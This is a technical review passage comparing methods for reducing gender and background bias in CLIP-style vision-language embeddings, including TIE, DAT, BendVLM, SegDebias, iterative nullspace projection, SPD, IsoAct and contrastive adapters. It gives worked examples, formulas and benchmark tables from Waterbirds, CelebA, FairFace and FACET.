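Applying a partial correction to both the text and image embeddings removes more bias than applying it to only one. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) correct both in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*. GPT-5 first writes several prompts for each group, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a masculine doctor" for men, and the method averages each group's embeddings. The differences between these averages span the bias subspace. Subtracting one average from another largely cancels what the prompts share, such as "doctor".

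Let $e$ be an embedding of length 1, $r$ the length of its component in the bias subspace and $q$ the length of the rest. The corrected embedding also has length 1, but its bias component has a length $\alpha$ between 0 and $r$. Its loss of meaning, $V$, is one minus its cosine similarity to $e$. The optimisation problem weighs the remaining bias against this loss:

$$\min_{0\le\alpha\le r}\ w_1\,\alpha+w_2\,V(\alpha),\qquad V(\alpha)=1-\alpha r-\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;q$$

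At $\alpha=r$ the embedding is unchanged. At $\alpha=0$ the result is the full projection, scaled to length 1, and the loss reaches its maximum of $1-q$. Because the right weights depend on the task, Lian and colleagues don't choose any. They put both costs on a scale from 0 to 1 and minimise the larger one:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \max\left\{\frac{\alpha}{r},\ \frac{V(\alpha)}{1-q}\right\}$$

The first cost rises with $\alpha$ and the second falls, so the best value is where they are equal. Solving for it gives

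$$\alpha^*=\frac{E-q\sqrt{E^2-r^2}}{E^2+q^2},\qquad E=r+\frac{1-q}{r}$$

For an embedding with $r$ = 0.6 and $q$ = 0.8, the formula gives $\alpha^*$ = 0.24, so 40% of the bias component remains. The corrected embedding has a similarity of 0.92 to the original, compared with 0.80 after full projection. For smaller bias components, between 38% and 40% remains. This share depends on putting both loss terms on the same scale. Without that step, only about 8% of a component of length 0.2 would remain.

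The paper also limits how much the similarity between an image and a text can change. If $V_I$ and $V_T$ are the losses for the image and the text, the change is at most

$$\sqrt{2V_I}+\sqrt{2V_T}$$

Even if the bias components on both sides have a length of only 0.1, this limit is 0.12. In the woodpecker example, a lead of 0.04 made the classifier 98% confident, so a change within the limit could easily reverse a prediction. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee concerns the geometry of the embeddings, not accuracy on a task.

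The table compares applying the method to texts only, to images only and to both, with ViT-L/14. The CelebA column shows the difference in how often the classifier recognises a hair colour between two groups, averaged over all pairs of four groups defined by gender and age. It gives the result for the hair colour with the larger average. The Flickr30K column shows MaxSkew by gender, multiplied by 100, in photo searches. Lower is better in both columns.

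| What the method corrects | CelebA, recognition gap | Flickr30K, search skew |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.0 | 20.3 |
| Text only | 41.1 | 13.3 |
| Images only | 41.7 | 13.4 |
| Both | 40.1 | 11.8 |

In each test, correcting only the text gives about 80% of the improvement from correcting both, and correcting only the images gives nearly the same result. The matrix rule predicts this similarity, because shrinking the bias component by the same factor on either side has nearly the same effect on the score. Shrinking it to 40% on both sides reduces the joint contribution to about 16%, so a text correction that removed 84% of the component might do as well as correcting both. Lian and colleagues conclude that both corrections are necessary, but their experiment doesn't include a text correction that strong.

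They also note that methods correcting both image and text embeddings did better in their comparison than methods correcting only text embeddings. One of the methods that corrects both is PRISM-mini, a plain projection. Applying it to the image embeddings as well as the text embeddings can't change the predicted class, so its advantage in classification must come from its prompts.

Even the full method reduced the CelebA gap by only about a tenth, though it raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 54.0 to 56.5. On FACET, a collection of photographs of people at work, the corresponding gap between men and women fell from 49.8 to 47.5 points and F1 hardly changed. Using DeepSeek or Gemini instead of GPT-5 to write the prompts changed the CelebA gap by at most 0.3 points, probably because rephrasing "male doctor" is much easier than guessing which biases a dataset has.

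### A different shift for each background

TIE, the method of Lu and colleagues, shifts the embeddings of all pictures with a water background by one vector and those of all pictures with a land background by another. Its derivation uses a simple model in which the class $y$ and the background $a$ are each 1 or −1. An image embedding has one coordinate that varies randomly around $a$, another that varies randomly around $y$, and further coordinates of pure noise. The derivation keeps the prompts fixed and solves for the shift $v_a$ for each background that maximises the sum of the accuracies in the four groups.

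Consider only the pictures with water. The classifier does best when its boundary lies halfway between the average waterbird and the average landbird. If $\mu_{y,a}$ is the average embedding of a group, the following shift moves that midpoint to zero:

$$v_a^*=-\tfrac12\big(\mu_{1,a}+\mu_{-1,a}\big)=(-a,\,0,\,\dots,\,0)$$

The bird coordinates of the two averages cancel, so the shift is only along the background axis. Lu and colleagues call this direction optimal, but accuracy in their model depends only on how much the shift changes the classifier's score, so a shift in another direction works just as well if it changes the score by the same amount. In effect, TIE gives the classifier one threshold for pictures with water and another for pictures with land, which no single change to the prompts can do.

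In practice, the direction comes from the text encoder. Let $v_a$ now be the embedding of a bias prompt such as "a photo with a water background", scaled to length 1. TIE computes the average component along it and subtracts that amount from every picture with this background:

$$x\leftarrow x-\lambda_a v_a,\qquad \lambda_a=\text{average of } x\cdot v_a \text{ over pictures with background } a$$

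Projection would subtract each picture's own component instead. The difference is large when the bias prompt also captures some of the bird. In the earlier example, a direction 30 degrees off the background axis made projection misclassify both common groups. The table shows the results of applying TIE with the same tilted direction for water and its opposite for land, using averages that weight both birds equally.

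| Picture | No correction | Tilted projection | Tilted shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | −0.46 | +0.029 (wrong) | −0.068 |
| Landbird on water | +0.10 (wrong) | −0.195 | −0.292 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.10 (wrong) | +0.195 | +0.292 |
| Waterbird on water | +0.46 | −0.029 (wrong) | +0.068 |

The shift lowers the score of every picture with water by 0.39. Any amount between 0.10 and 0.46 would separate the two birds, so the direction doesn't have to be precise. The shift moves both birds by the same amount, so it preserves the difference between them, which projection can delete. On Waterbirds, Lu and colleagues tried 36 combinations of one word for land and one for water, and 225 combinations of two words for each. TIE was clearly less sensitive to the wording than RoboShot.

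The size of the shift is a weaker point of TIE. The midpoint in the theory gives both classes equal weight, which requires class labels. TIE instead uses a plain average over all pictures with a given background, and according to Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, its published code computes this average on the training split. In the Waterbirds training split, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds. With the tilted direction, that mix would increase the shift enough to erase the correct class's lead of 0.068 for the waterbird on water.

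Lu and colleagues tested whether the image embeddings of waterbirds and landbirds on the same background differ in their average component along the bias prompt. They found no significant difference for ViT-B or ViT-L. This suggests that the bias prompt isn't much more aligned with one type of bird than the other on these backbones, though it doesn't prove that the averages are equal.

### What if nobody has labelled the backgrounds?

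TIE needs no class labels, but it does need a background label for every picture it classifies. When those labels are missing, Lu and colleagues use TIE*, which first predicts the background zero-shot from the bias prompts. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The second column comes from Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, who subtract the same vector, the average image embedding, from every picture's embedding. They list the same starting accuracies.

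| Backbone | No shift | Same shift for all | TIE* (inferred background) | TIE (true background) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 47.2% | 61.2% | 71.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 53.7% | 61.6% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 45.8% | 34.1% | 53.0% |

For ViT-L/14, applying the same shift to every image embedding produces about half of TIE's improvement, so much of the original error must have been a preference for one bird class regardless of background. Choosing each image's shift by its true background label adds another 25 points, but using inferred labels, as TIE* does, adds only 8. TIE* also reduces this backbone's average accuracy from 83.7% to 79.0%, while TIE leaves it about the same.

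Mistakes about the background do harm because they shift a picture's embedding the wrong way. In the bird example, with an exact direction, the correct shift lowers the score of the landbird on water from 0.10 to −0.18. If TIE* mistook the water for land, it would raise the score to 0.38. Lu and colleagues also trained a small network on 100 to 1,000 labelled pictures to recognise backgrounds. With ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy rose almost in proportion to the accuracy of the inferred backgrounds, and with 1,000 labels it nearly matched TIE's.

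The wording of the bias prompts matters for the same reason. With ViT-B/32, TIE* reached 67.6% when the prompts used one template and 56.1% when they were just "land" and "water". Averaging five descriptions of each background improved ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50 by about four points and made no difference for ViT-L/14.

Lu and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 does worse because the bias directions in its text and image embeddings don't match well. This fits the modest result with true background labels, although TIE* loses another 19 points because it infers some backgrounds incorrectly.

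Gender is easier to infer than background. On CelebA, TIE and TIE* had nearly identical worst-group accuracies with two of the three backbones. With the third, ViT-L/14, TIE raised worst-group accuracy from 73.4% to 84.6%, and TIE* raised it to 82.0%. On skin photographs with coloured patches, classified with BiomedCLIP, worst-group accuracy was 42.2% without correction, 65.9% with TIE and 61.1% with TIE*. On the satellite photographs, both methods raised it by only about two points.

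### Comparing each picture with typical examples

The density-aware translation of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, or DAT, keeps the embeddings as they are and changes the scores. It starts with group prompts, such as "a photo of a landbird in water", and a set of reference images for each group. It picks references whose average lies close to the group's average, so that they are typical of the group. For a new picture $x$, it finds the $k$ nearest references in each group $g$ and computes

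$$D_g(x)=\frac1k\sum_{o}\frac{\text{dist}_k(x)}{\text{dist}_k(o)}$$

The sum runs over these $k$ neighbours $o$, and $\text{dist}_k$ is the distance from an image to its $k$-th nearest reference. A value near 1 means that the picture is about as close to the references as they are to each other. A higher value means that it is unusual for the group. DAT then reduces the picture's similarity to the group prompt, $s_g(x)$, accordingly:

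$$\tilde s_g(x)=\frac{s_g(x)}{(D_g(x)+\varepsilon)^{\kappa}}$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the correction. For each class, DAT also averages the corrected group scores with the score of the plain class prompt. It chooses the class with the highest value among all the group scores and averages.

Suppose a picture of a landbird on water has a similarity of 0.25 to "waterbird in water" and 0.24 to "landbird in water", with $D$ = 1.10 and 1.02 respectively. With $\kappa$ = 10, the setting for Waterbirds, the corrected scores are about 0.10 and 0.20, so DAT predicts "landbird". The prompts slightly favoured "waterbird", but the 8% difference in $D$ makes the "landbird" score twice as high. At this setting, DAT behaves much like a classifier that compares the picture with labelled examples.

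DAT needs reference images labelled with both class and attribute, 224 in all on Waterbirds. A variant, DAT*, infers the attribute with bias prompts, but its formulas still group the reference images by their true class. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues consider both versions zero-shot because neither trains any part of the model, but a user without labelled examples of each class couldn't apply either one.

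The table shows worst-group accuracies.

| Backbone | Waterbirds, none | Waterbirds, DAT* | Waterbirds, DAT | CelebA, none | CelebA, DAT* | CelebA, DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 64.0% | 75.1% | 78.9% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 79.8% | 83.3% | 73.4% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 63.7% | 75.1% | 69.7% | 78.5% | 80.8% |

DAT did better than TIE on Waterbirds with all three backbones, and by 22 points with ResNet-50. The gains on CelebA were smaller, and there was none with ViT-B/32. On the satellite photographs, DAT raised worst-group accuracy from 18.1% to 27.8%, whereas DAT* reached only 18.6%.

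Only part of the improvement on Waterbirds comes from the references. Group prompts with the average image subtracted already reached 58% to 67% without any labels. Over that baseline, DAT adds 16 or 17 points on each backbone, and DAT* adds 13 with ViT-L/14 but only 5 with each of the other two.

The references don't have to be perfectly labelled. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues assigned 15% of them to the wrong group, worst-group accuracy changed by less than one point on every backbone. The strength of the correction, $\kappa$, could be harder to set for a new dataset, since the paper uses $\kappa$ = 10 for DAT on Waterbirds but $\kappa$ = 1 on CelebA and for DAT* on Waterbirds.

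### Using images to correct the query

*BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also uses reference images, but to correct the text embeddings. It is designed for systems that receive one query at a time and don't know the classes in advance. The bias direction can differ between queries, because the direction from "male nurse" to "female nurse" may not match the direction from "baby boy" to "baby girl". BendVLM therefore computes a new correction for each query, in two steps.

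In the first step, a small language model adds the attribute to the query, turning "a photo of a nurse" into "a photo of a male nurse" and "a photo of a female nurse". BendVLM subtracts the original query's embedding from the embedding of each new query, then removes the directions of these differences from the original query's embedding. It also removes the directions of general texts such as "a picture of a man". For these it uses the full embeddings instead of differences, so this part has the same weakness as plain projection with bias prompts.

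The second step uses images with gender labels but no class labels. For each gender, it finds the 100 reference images most similar to the partly corrected query $z'$ and averages their embeddings, giving $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. It then looks for the vector closest to $z'$ that is equally similar to both averages. The paper's solution for two groups looks complicated, but it simplifies to

$$z^*\propto z'-\frac{d\cdot z'}{d\cdot d}\,d,\qquad d=\mu_1-\mu_2$$

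This is another projection, like the "neutralise" step for word vectors, but the direction comes from pictures of men and women instead of words. It could therefore correct a mismatch between the gender directions in the text and image embeddings.

Gerych and colleagues tested each step with ViT-L/14 on CelebA, using four hair colours as queries. MaxSkew here compares each gender's share of the top 500 results with its share of the collection. The AUC is the probability that a picture with the right hair colour scores higher than one without it. The table gives the AUC for the gender with the lower value.

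| Correction | MaxSkew | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 0.761 |
| Plain projection (Chuang and colleagues) | 0.295 | 0.807 |
| BendVLM, text step only | 0.308 | 0.796 |
| BendVLM, image step only | 0.204 | 0.754 |
| BendVLM, both steps | 0.132 | 0.802 |

The text step helps the classifier tell hair colours apart, and the image step makes the search results more even. The reference images add almost nothing to classification, since plain projection has about the same AUC as the full method.

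In this test, the reference images came from CelebA too. When Gerych and colleagues used FairFace as the reference instead, MaxSkew was 0.116 and AUC was 0.791, so the reference images don't have to come from the same collection as the test images.

Correcting for gender made the results less even by race. On FairFace, the full method increased racial skew by 25% or 38%, depending on the measure. The image step alone left it about the same, while the text step alone increased it more than the full method did. Gerych and colleagues therefore suspect that the projection in the text step is the cause. The projection methods of Chuang and colleagues also increased racial skew.

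### Editing the picture itself

*SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) edits the picture before encoding it. The user doesn't have to specify the bias, only which part of the picture defines the class, such as the bird or the hair. One program finds that part and another traces its outline. The method then alters everything outside the outline until the embedding of the surroundings is equally similar to every class prompt, to within 0.001. Finally, it puts the bird or hair back and classifies the edited picture. The alteration takes less than 70 milliseconds on average on a data-centre GPU.

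With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.3% to 71.6% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.6% on CelebA. Average accuracy rose by four points on Waterbirds and fell by two or three on CelebA. In the same tests, BendVLM's worst-group accuracy was 64.3% on Waterbirds and 70.9% on CelebA, the latter slightly below the uncorrected classifier's. This again suggests that balancing each query between groups doesn't ensure accurate classification.

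Smaller backbones benefited less. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 36.4% with ViT-B/16 and from 41.5% to 50.2% with ViT-B/32, but average accuracy fell by five and eight points, respectively.

Wu and Cai also tried simpler ways of treating the background on Waterbirds:

| Treatment of the background | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Mask it completely | 56.5% | 88.9% |
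| Fill it with noise | 33.9% | 60.2% |
| Put the bird on a random noisy background | 64.3% | 86.2% |
| Make it equally similar to both prompts | 71.6% | 88.2% |

Even with the original background completely masked, the classifier misclassified 43.5% of its worst group. Some of these errors probably come from birds that are hard to recognise or from a general preference for one class. A blank area also affects the embedding and may favour one of the prompts. This would explain why a background the method has adjusted to be neutral works better than a blank one.

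The method depends on separating the class from its surroundings. This is easy for a bird but harder for "nurse", where the uniform and the hospital may be part of the evidence. Even cutting out the hair leaves some information about gender, because its length and style are still visible in the picture.

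## What bias remains after projection, and what does training on labelled data add?

Projection removes the direction along which a bias was measured, so measuring along that direction again will find no bias, even if some remains elsewhere in the vectors. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined the word vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had corrected. They selected the 500 most male-leaning and the 500 most female-leaning words by their original position on the he/she direction, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then clustered the corrected vectors into two groups without using gender labels. The groups matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. A classifier trained on 1,000 strongly leaning words predicted the lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

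This happens because the similarity of two words depends on all directions, and projection removes only one. If "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a gender component of 0.3, deleting it lowers their dot product by just 0.09. "Nurse" is then no closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours still include "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down receptionists could mark down nurses too, without using the gender direction.

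Some of the clustering is harmless. The most female-leaning words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which any good set of word vectors should place near each other. But this doesn't explain the result for professions. After the correction, the number of male-leaning words among a profession's nearest neighbours still correlated at 0.61 with the profession's original bias, down from 0.75.

### Removing information or removing its effect

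The objection is less damaging for a zero-shot classifier. Projecting the prompt embeddings stops an image's component along the deleted direction from affecting any score, although another program could still predict gender from the image embedding.

Other features that correlate with gender can still affect the score. Suppose embeddings have three coordinates: work clothing (positive for nurses, negative for doctors), the gender direction (positive for women) and hair length. The nurse prompt is (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) and the doctor prompt is (-0.5, -0.4, -0.3). All four people in the table are nurses, so a negative score is an error.

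| Picture | Score for "nurse" | After deleting the gender direction |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, long hair (0.3, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Woman, short hair (0.3, 0.6, −0.6) | 0.21 | −0.03 (wrong) |
| Man, long hair (0.3, −0.6, 0.6) | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Man, short hair (0.3, −0.6, −0.6) | −0.27 (wrong) | −0.03 (wrong) |

The corrected classifier gives men and women with the same hair the same score. But it recognises only nurses with long hair, so if 90% of the male nurses and 20% of the female nurses have short hair, it recognises 10% of the men and 80% of the women.

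A debiasing method can aim to remove gender information from the embedding, so that no program of a certain kind can recover it, or to remove gender's effect on one decision. Projecting the prompts aims at the second goal and leaves the image embeddings unchanged. Anyone who wants to publish embeddings for other people to build on needs something closer to the first.

### Removing one direction after another

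Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a method for removing information, called iterative nullspace projection. It needs a set of vectors with attribute labels and repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute from the vectors.
2. Delete the direction $w$ that the probe uses, by multiplying every vector by $I-\frac{ww^T}{w\cdot w}$.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and stop when it does no better than always guessing the most common label.

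Each new probe has to find a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method requires the user to choose word pairs, but this one doesn't, because the probes find the directions in the data.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of projection on word vectors. A linear classifier could tell male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100% accuracy before the procedure and 49.3% afterwards, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. This doesn't contradict the method's guarantee, which covers only linear probes, but it shows that the vectors still contained gender information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) therefore uses neural networks as the probes and moves each vector to a point where the network can't tell the groups apart.

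Removing information from a whole dataset also doesn't ensure that a classifier treats groups equally. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a probe may be unable to predict gender across all professions together but still be able to predict it among nurses. They suggest training each probe on members of a single class. This should be especially useful for data like Waterbirds, where a probe for water backgrounds trained on all the pictures would also learn to recognise waterbirds, so deleting its direction would remove some information about the class.

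Fewer than 35 rounds may be enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removes only the direction between the two groups' average vectors. This protected against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and it changed the neighbourhoods of other words less.

One step can be enough if it makes the two groups' averages coincide. A linear probe $w\cdot x+b$ then has the same average output for both groups. With a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, the average loss is no higher if everyone gets that average output than if the output varies (this is Jensen's inequality), so the probe can't do better than giving everyone the same answer. A trained probe usually points in a different direction from the line between the averages, because it also takes the spread of the data into account. Deleting the probe's direction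 then leaves the averages apart, so another probe can still partly separate the groups.

### How much gender remains in CLIP's embeddings

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, measured the bias that remains in CLIP ViT-B/32 after different corrections. SFID, an earlier method, edits individual coordinates. It trains a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) to predict gender, finds the 100 of the 512 coordinates that the forest relies on most, and replaces them with their averages over images for which the forest's predictions had low confidence. Zhao and colleagues' method, SPD, uses iterative nullspace projection instead. The table shows how accurately linear probes could predict three attributes from FairFace portraits after each correction for gender.

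| Correction for gender | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| SFID, 100 coordinates | 94.0% | 71.3% | 59.9% |
| SPD, 1 direction | 92.9% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| SPD, 5 directions | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| SPD, 10 directions | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |

Replacing a fifth of the coordinates barely made gender harder for a probe to predict, because the remaining coordinates carry nearly the same information. Removing one learned direction didn't help much either, and after removing ten, the probe still scored nine points above chance.

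Correcting for gender barely changed the accuracy for race and age, but removing ten directions for race lowered the accuracy for gender to 68.3% and for age to 47.5%. Removing ten for age lowered the accuracy for gender to 55.5%, even lower than removing ten for gender did. Removing only five directions lowered the accuracy for other attributes by at most two points. The later directions therefore seem to contain a lot of information besides the attribute they are meant to remove.

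Zhao and colleagues also argue that SFID damages other attributes because the lists of important coordinates overlap. Of the 100 coordinates chosen for each attribute, gender shares 37 with race and 31 with age, while age and race share 20. Two random lists would share about 19.5, so the overlap between age and race is about what chance would produce. The probe results don't show much damage from SFID either.

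Zhao and colleagues tested whether making gender harder to read from the embeddings also makes classification fairer, which is what matters to users. They removed five directions and tested the classifier on FACET's photographs of people in 52 occupations.

| Model | Correction | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | None | 51.9% | 11.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | SFID | 50.9% | 9.6 |
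| CLIP ResNet-50 | SPD | 51.4% | 9.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | None | 52.2% | 11.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | SFID | 52.1% | 10.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | SPD | 51.3% | 9.9 |

The definition of the gap is uncertain. The paper's formula compares how often the classifier names each occupation for the two groups, but the average difference over 52 occupations can't exceed 2/52, or 3.8 points. The published values probably compare how often the classifier recognises people who really have the occupation.

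Either way, the two corrections reduced the gap by nearly the same amount, although with ViT-B/32 SFID left gender readable at 94% and SPD at 68%. Making gender much harder to read therefore added almost no fairness in this test. On these two models and a third, XVLM, SPD lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.4 points. In a search for the photograph that matches a caption, SPD put the right photograph first slightly more often with one model and less often with the other two, by at most 1.6 points.

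SPD also adds the same neutral vector back to every embedding after the projection. This raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points over projection alone and hardly changed the gap. As with the modality gap, a vector that all images share can only change the classifier's fixed preferences between classes.

### Corrections that keep a vector's length

CLIP embeddings normally have length 1, and projection shortens them. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IsoAct*, rotate each embedding instead. They first find a direction $u$ of length 1 that separates the groups well relative to the spread within each group. Let $p=x\cdot u$ be the component of an image embedding $x$ along it, and $h$ the rest of the embedding, scaled to length 1. The method chooses a new component $p'$ and rebuilds the vector as

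$$x'=p'\,u+\sqrt{1-p'^2}\;h$$

At the standard strength, $p'$ is the component along $u$ of a neutral vector, which is an average over images whose group a classifier can't predict confidently. If $p$ is 0.6 and the neutral value is 0.1, the embedding changes from $0.6u+0.8h$ to $0.1u+0.995h$. Its length is still 1, but distances between embeddings can change because they rotate by different angles.

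For CLIP, this is close to an existing method. If the neutral value is zero, the result is $h$, the same as projecting and then rescaling, as in the "neutralise" step for word vectors. The length matters more for other kinds of data that Park and colleagues study, such as the positions of drug molecules in proteins, where an ordinary projection can produce an invalid rotation.

In their test with CLIP ViT-B/32, a linear probe read gender with these accuracies:

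| Correction | Gender probe | Right photograph found first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 58.8% |
| SFID | 76.1% | 57.1% |
| IsoAct | 65.7% | 58.7% |
| SPD | 54.8% | 58.1% |

IsoAct left search accuracy almost unchanged, but it reduced a probe's above-chance accuracy at predicting gender by less than half. With two gender labels, it can find only one direction, whereas SPD can remove several. For age, IsoAct did better than SPD. Park and colleagues say that lower probe accuracy doesn't prove that the information is gone or that a classifier is fair.

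Park and colleagues' probe scores only 77.2% on the uncorrected embeddings, while Zhao and colleagues' scores 94.7% with the same encoder and the same collection of faces. A likely reason is that Park and colleagues trained their probe on 3,500 portraits, which is few for 512 coordinates. A weak probe makes a correction look more thorough than it is, so a result like 54.8% depends on the probe as well as the embeddings.

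### Training a prompt against an adversary

Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, cite Gonen and Goldberg as their reason for not editing embeddings directly. They keep CLIP's encoders fixed and train two new word vectors that go in front of queries such as "a photo of a smart person". They also train a second network, the adversary, to predict the gender of the person in a portrait from only the portrait's similarity scores with a list of such queries. The new word vectors are meant to make the adversary's predictions fail.

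Fooling the adversary is easy if every query gets the same score for every picture, but that would make the model useless. Berg and colleagues therefore also train on ordinary image-caption pairs. If $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's loss and $L_{\text{itc}}$ the contrastive loss on those pairs, the word vectors minimise

$$-L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda L_{\text{itc}}$$

while the adversary minimises $L_{\text{adv}}$. This requires portraits with gender labels and a set of captioned pictures, but no class labels.

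With ViT-B/16 on FairFace, MaxSkew for gender fell from 0.233 to 0.113 with the caption loss and to 0.073 without it. However, the share of captions whose photograph appeared in the top five results dropped from 85.9% to 64.2% without the caption loss, whereas it rose to 88.5% with it. On UTKFace, another face dataset, vectors trained on FairFace lowered MaxSkew by 37% but made a second measure of skew 17% worse.

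This method leaves the image embeddings unchanged, so gender can be read from them as easily as before, and Gonen and Goldberg's objection about hidden information still applies. The method aims to reduce gender's effect on scores, and it trains on only ten adjectives, such as "smart" and "criminal". On FACET, Zhao and colleagues found that Berg and colleagues' prompts reduced the gap from 11.6 to 10.6 with ViT-B/32, a smaller reduction than SFID or SPD achieved.

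### Why ordinary training can make the worst group worse

Training on labelled pictures of the actual classes can raise a classifier's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy in the worst group. In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) trained a linear classifier on ResNet-50 embeddings of the Waterbirds training split. Its worst-group accuracy was 7.9%, a figure Chuang and colleagues also list, compared with 36.6% for the zero-shot classifier with the same embeddings. On CelebA, training lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 11.9%. Average accuracy rose to 93.5% on Waterbirds and 94.7% on CelebA.

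The mix of training pictures is lopsided, though the labels are correct. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the Waterbirds training split right. The training pictures with a land background show 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds, a ratio of 62 to 1. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over this mix, so the best classifier for it should label a bird on land as a waterbird only if its appearance is more than 62 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. On water, the odds against a landbird are only about 6 to 1, so waterbirds on land should have the highest error rate. On CelebA, the odds against a man being blond are 48 to 1.

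A zero-shot classifier has its own associations from the web, but it never learns the odds in the labelled data. Better embeddings can partly offset the effect of learning those odds, since clear evidence about the bird can outweigh a strong expectation. With ViT-L/14, the trained classifier reached 65.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 25.7% zero-shot in the same tests. On CelebA, the trained classifier still did worse, at 28.3% compared with 62.1% zero-shot.

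### Pulling rare and common groups together

Zhang and Ré train a small network, called an adapter, that takes an image embedding and outputs a new one. The classifier then compares the new embedding with the usual class prompts. An adapter trained in the ordinary way has the same problem as before. On CelebA with ResNet-50, its accuracy in the worst group is 36.1%.

Their remedy is to use the zero-shot classifier's mistakes as a guide to the rare groups. For each class, they choose a misclassified picture $u$, a set $\mathcal P$ of $P$ correctly classified pictures of the same class, and a set $\mathcal M$ of similar-looking pictures from other classes. If $f$ is the adapter's output scaled to length 1, the loss is

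$$-\frac1P\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\log\frac{e^{f(u)\cdot f(p)/\tau}}{e^{f(u)\cdot f(p)/\tau}+\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}e^{f(u)\cdot f(m)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. Lowering it moves the misclassified waterbird towards other waterbirds and away from landbirds. Zhang and Ré add an ordinary classification loss in which misclassified and correctly classified pictures count equally.

Training the contrastive adapter requires class labels but no background labels. With ResNet-50, it raised worst-group accuracy to 83.7% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA. With only 100 training pictures, one of them from the smallest group, it still beat the zero-shot classifier on Waterbirds by 20.8 points. But an ordinary adapter did better on a dataset of animals with balanced groups, reaching 70.7% compared with 62.0% for the contrastive adapter.

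### Using projection to find the rare groups

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses projection in the opposite way from Chuang and colleagues. It deletes the class prompts' directions from the image embeddings and trains a classifier on what is left. Much of the information about the bird is gone, so this classifier has to rely more on the background, and its mistakes are likely to be pictures with an unusual background. In the Waterbirds training split, its mistakes included 80% of the waterbirds on land, compared with 46% for the zero-shot mistakes that Zhang and Ré use.

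Combining the class label with "misclassified" or "not misclassified" gives four inferred groups. Zhu and colleagues then train a linear classifier to predict the group $g$. If $h_g(x)$ is its score for group $g$ and $\beta_g$ the group's share of the training pictures, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{h_g(x)+\tau\log\beta_g}}{\sum_{g'}e^{h_{g'}(x)+\tau\log\beta_{g'}}}$$

with $\tau$ close to 1. The added term already accounts for how rare each group is, so the scores $h_g$ don't have to learn it. After training, the term is dropped, and with it the odds of 62 to 1. The final classifier adds up the weights of the two groups in each class.

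Zhu and colleagues call this sum optimal for the average of the group accuracies, but that seems too strong. The optimal rule adds the probabilities of the picture under each group. The scores are logarithms, so adding them multiplies those probabilities instead. The sum is better seen as an approximation, which is convenient because it leaves one weight vector per class.

They also tested the parts separately with ResNet-50. These are the worst-group accuracies:

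| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear classifier | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| Inferred groups, no adjustment for rarity | 54.4% | 29.4% |
| Adjustment, groups inferred without projection | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| Full method | 84.3% | 91.1% |
| Adjustment with true group labels | 86.8% | 91.5% |

All five classifiers are linear and use the same embeddings, so missing information about birds can't explain the 7.9%. Adjusting for rarity makes the largest difference. Knowing the true groups adds only 2.5 points on Waterbirds and almost nothing on CelebA.

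### Kernels and generated text

*FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) corrects the image and text embeddings together. It uses kernel functions, which can change the embeddings nonlinearly, whereas a projection is limited to linear changes. It looks for new embeddings that depend on the class but as little as possible on the unwanted attribute. The optimisation alternates between steps with exact solutions, which makes training 4 to 10 times faster than with earlier methods. The method works with or without true labels.

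In the comparison in *Text-Only Training*, FairerCLIP reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14 and 75.4% with ResNet-50. FairerCLIP did less well on other attributes in CelebA. With ResNet-50 and hats as the spurious attribute, its worst-group accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 61.9% for the uncorrected classifier.
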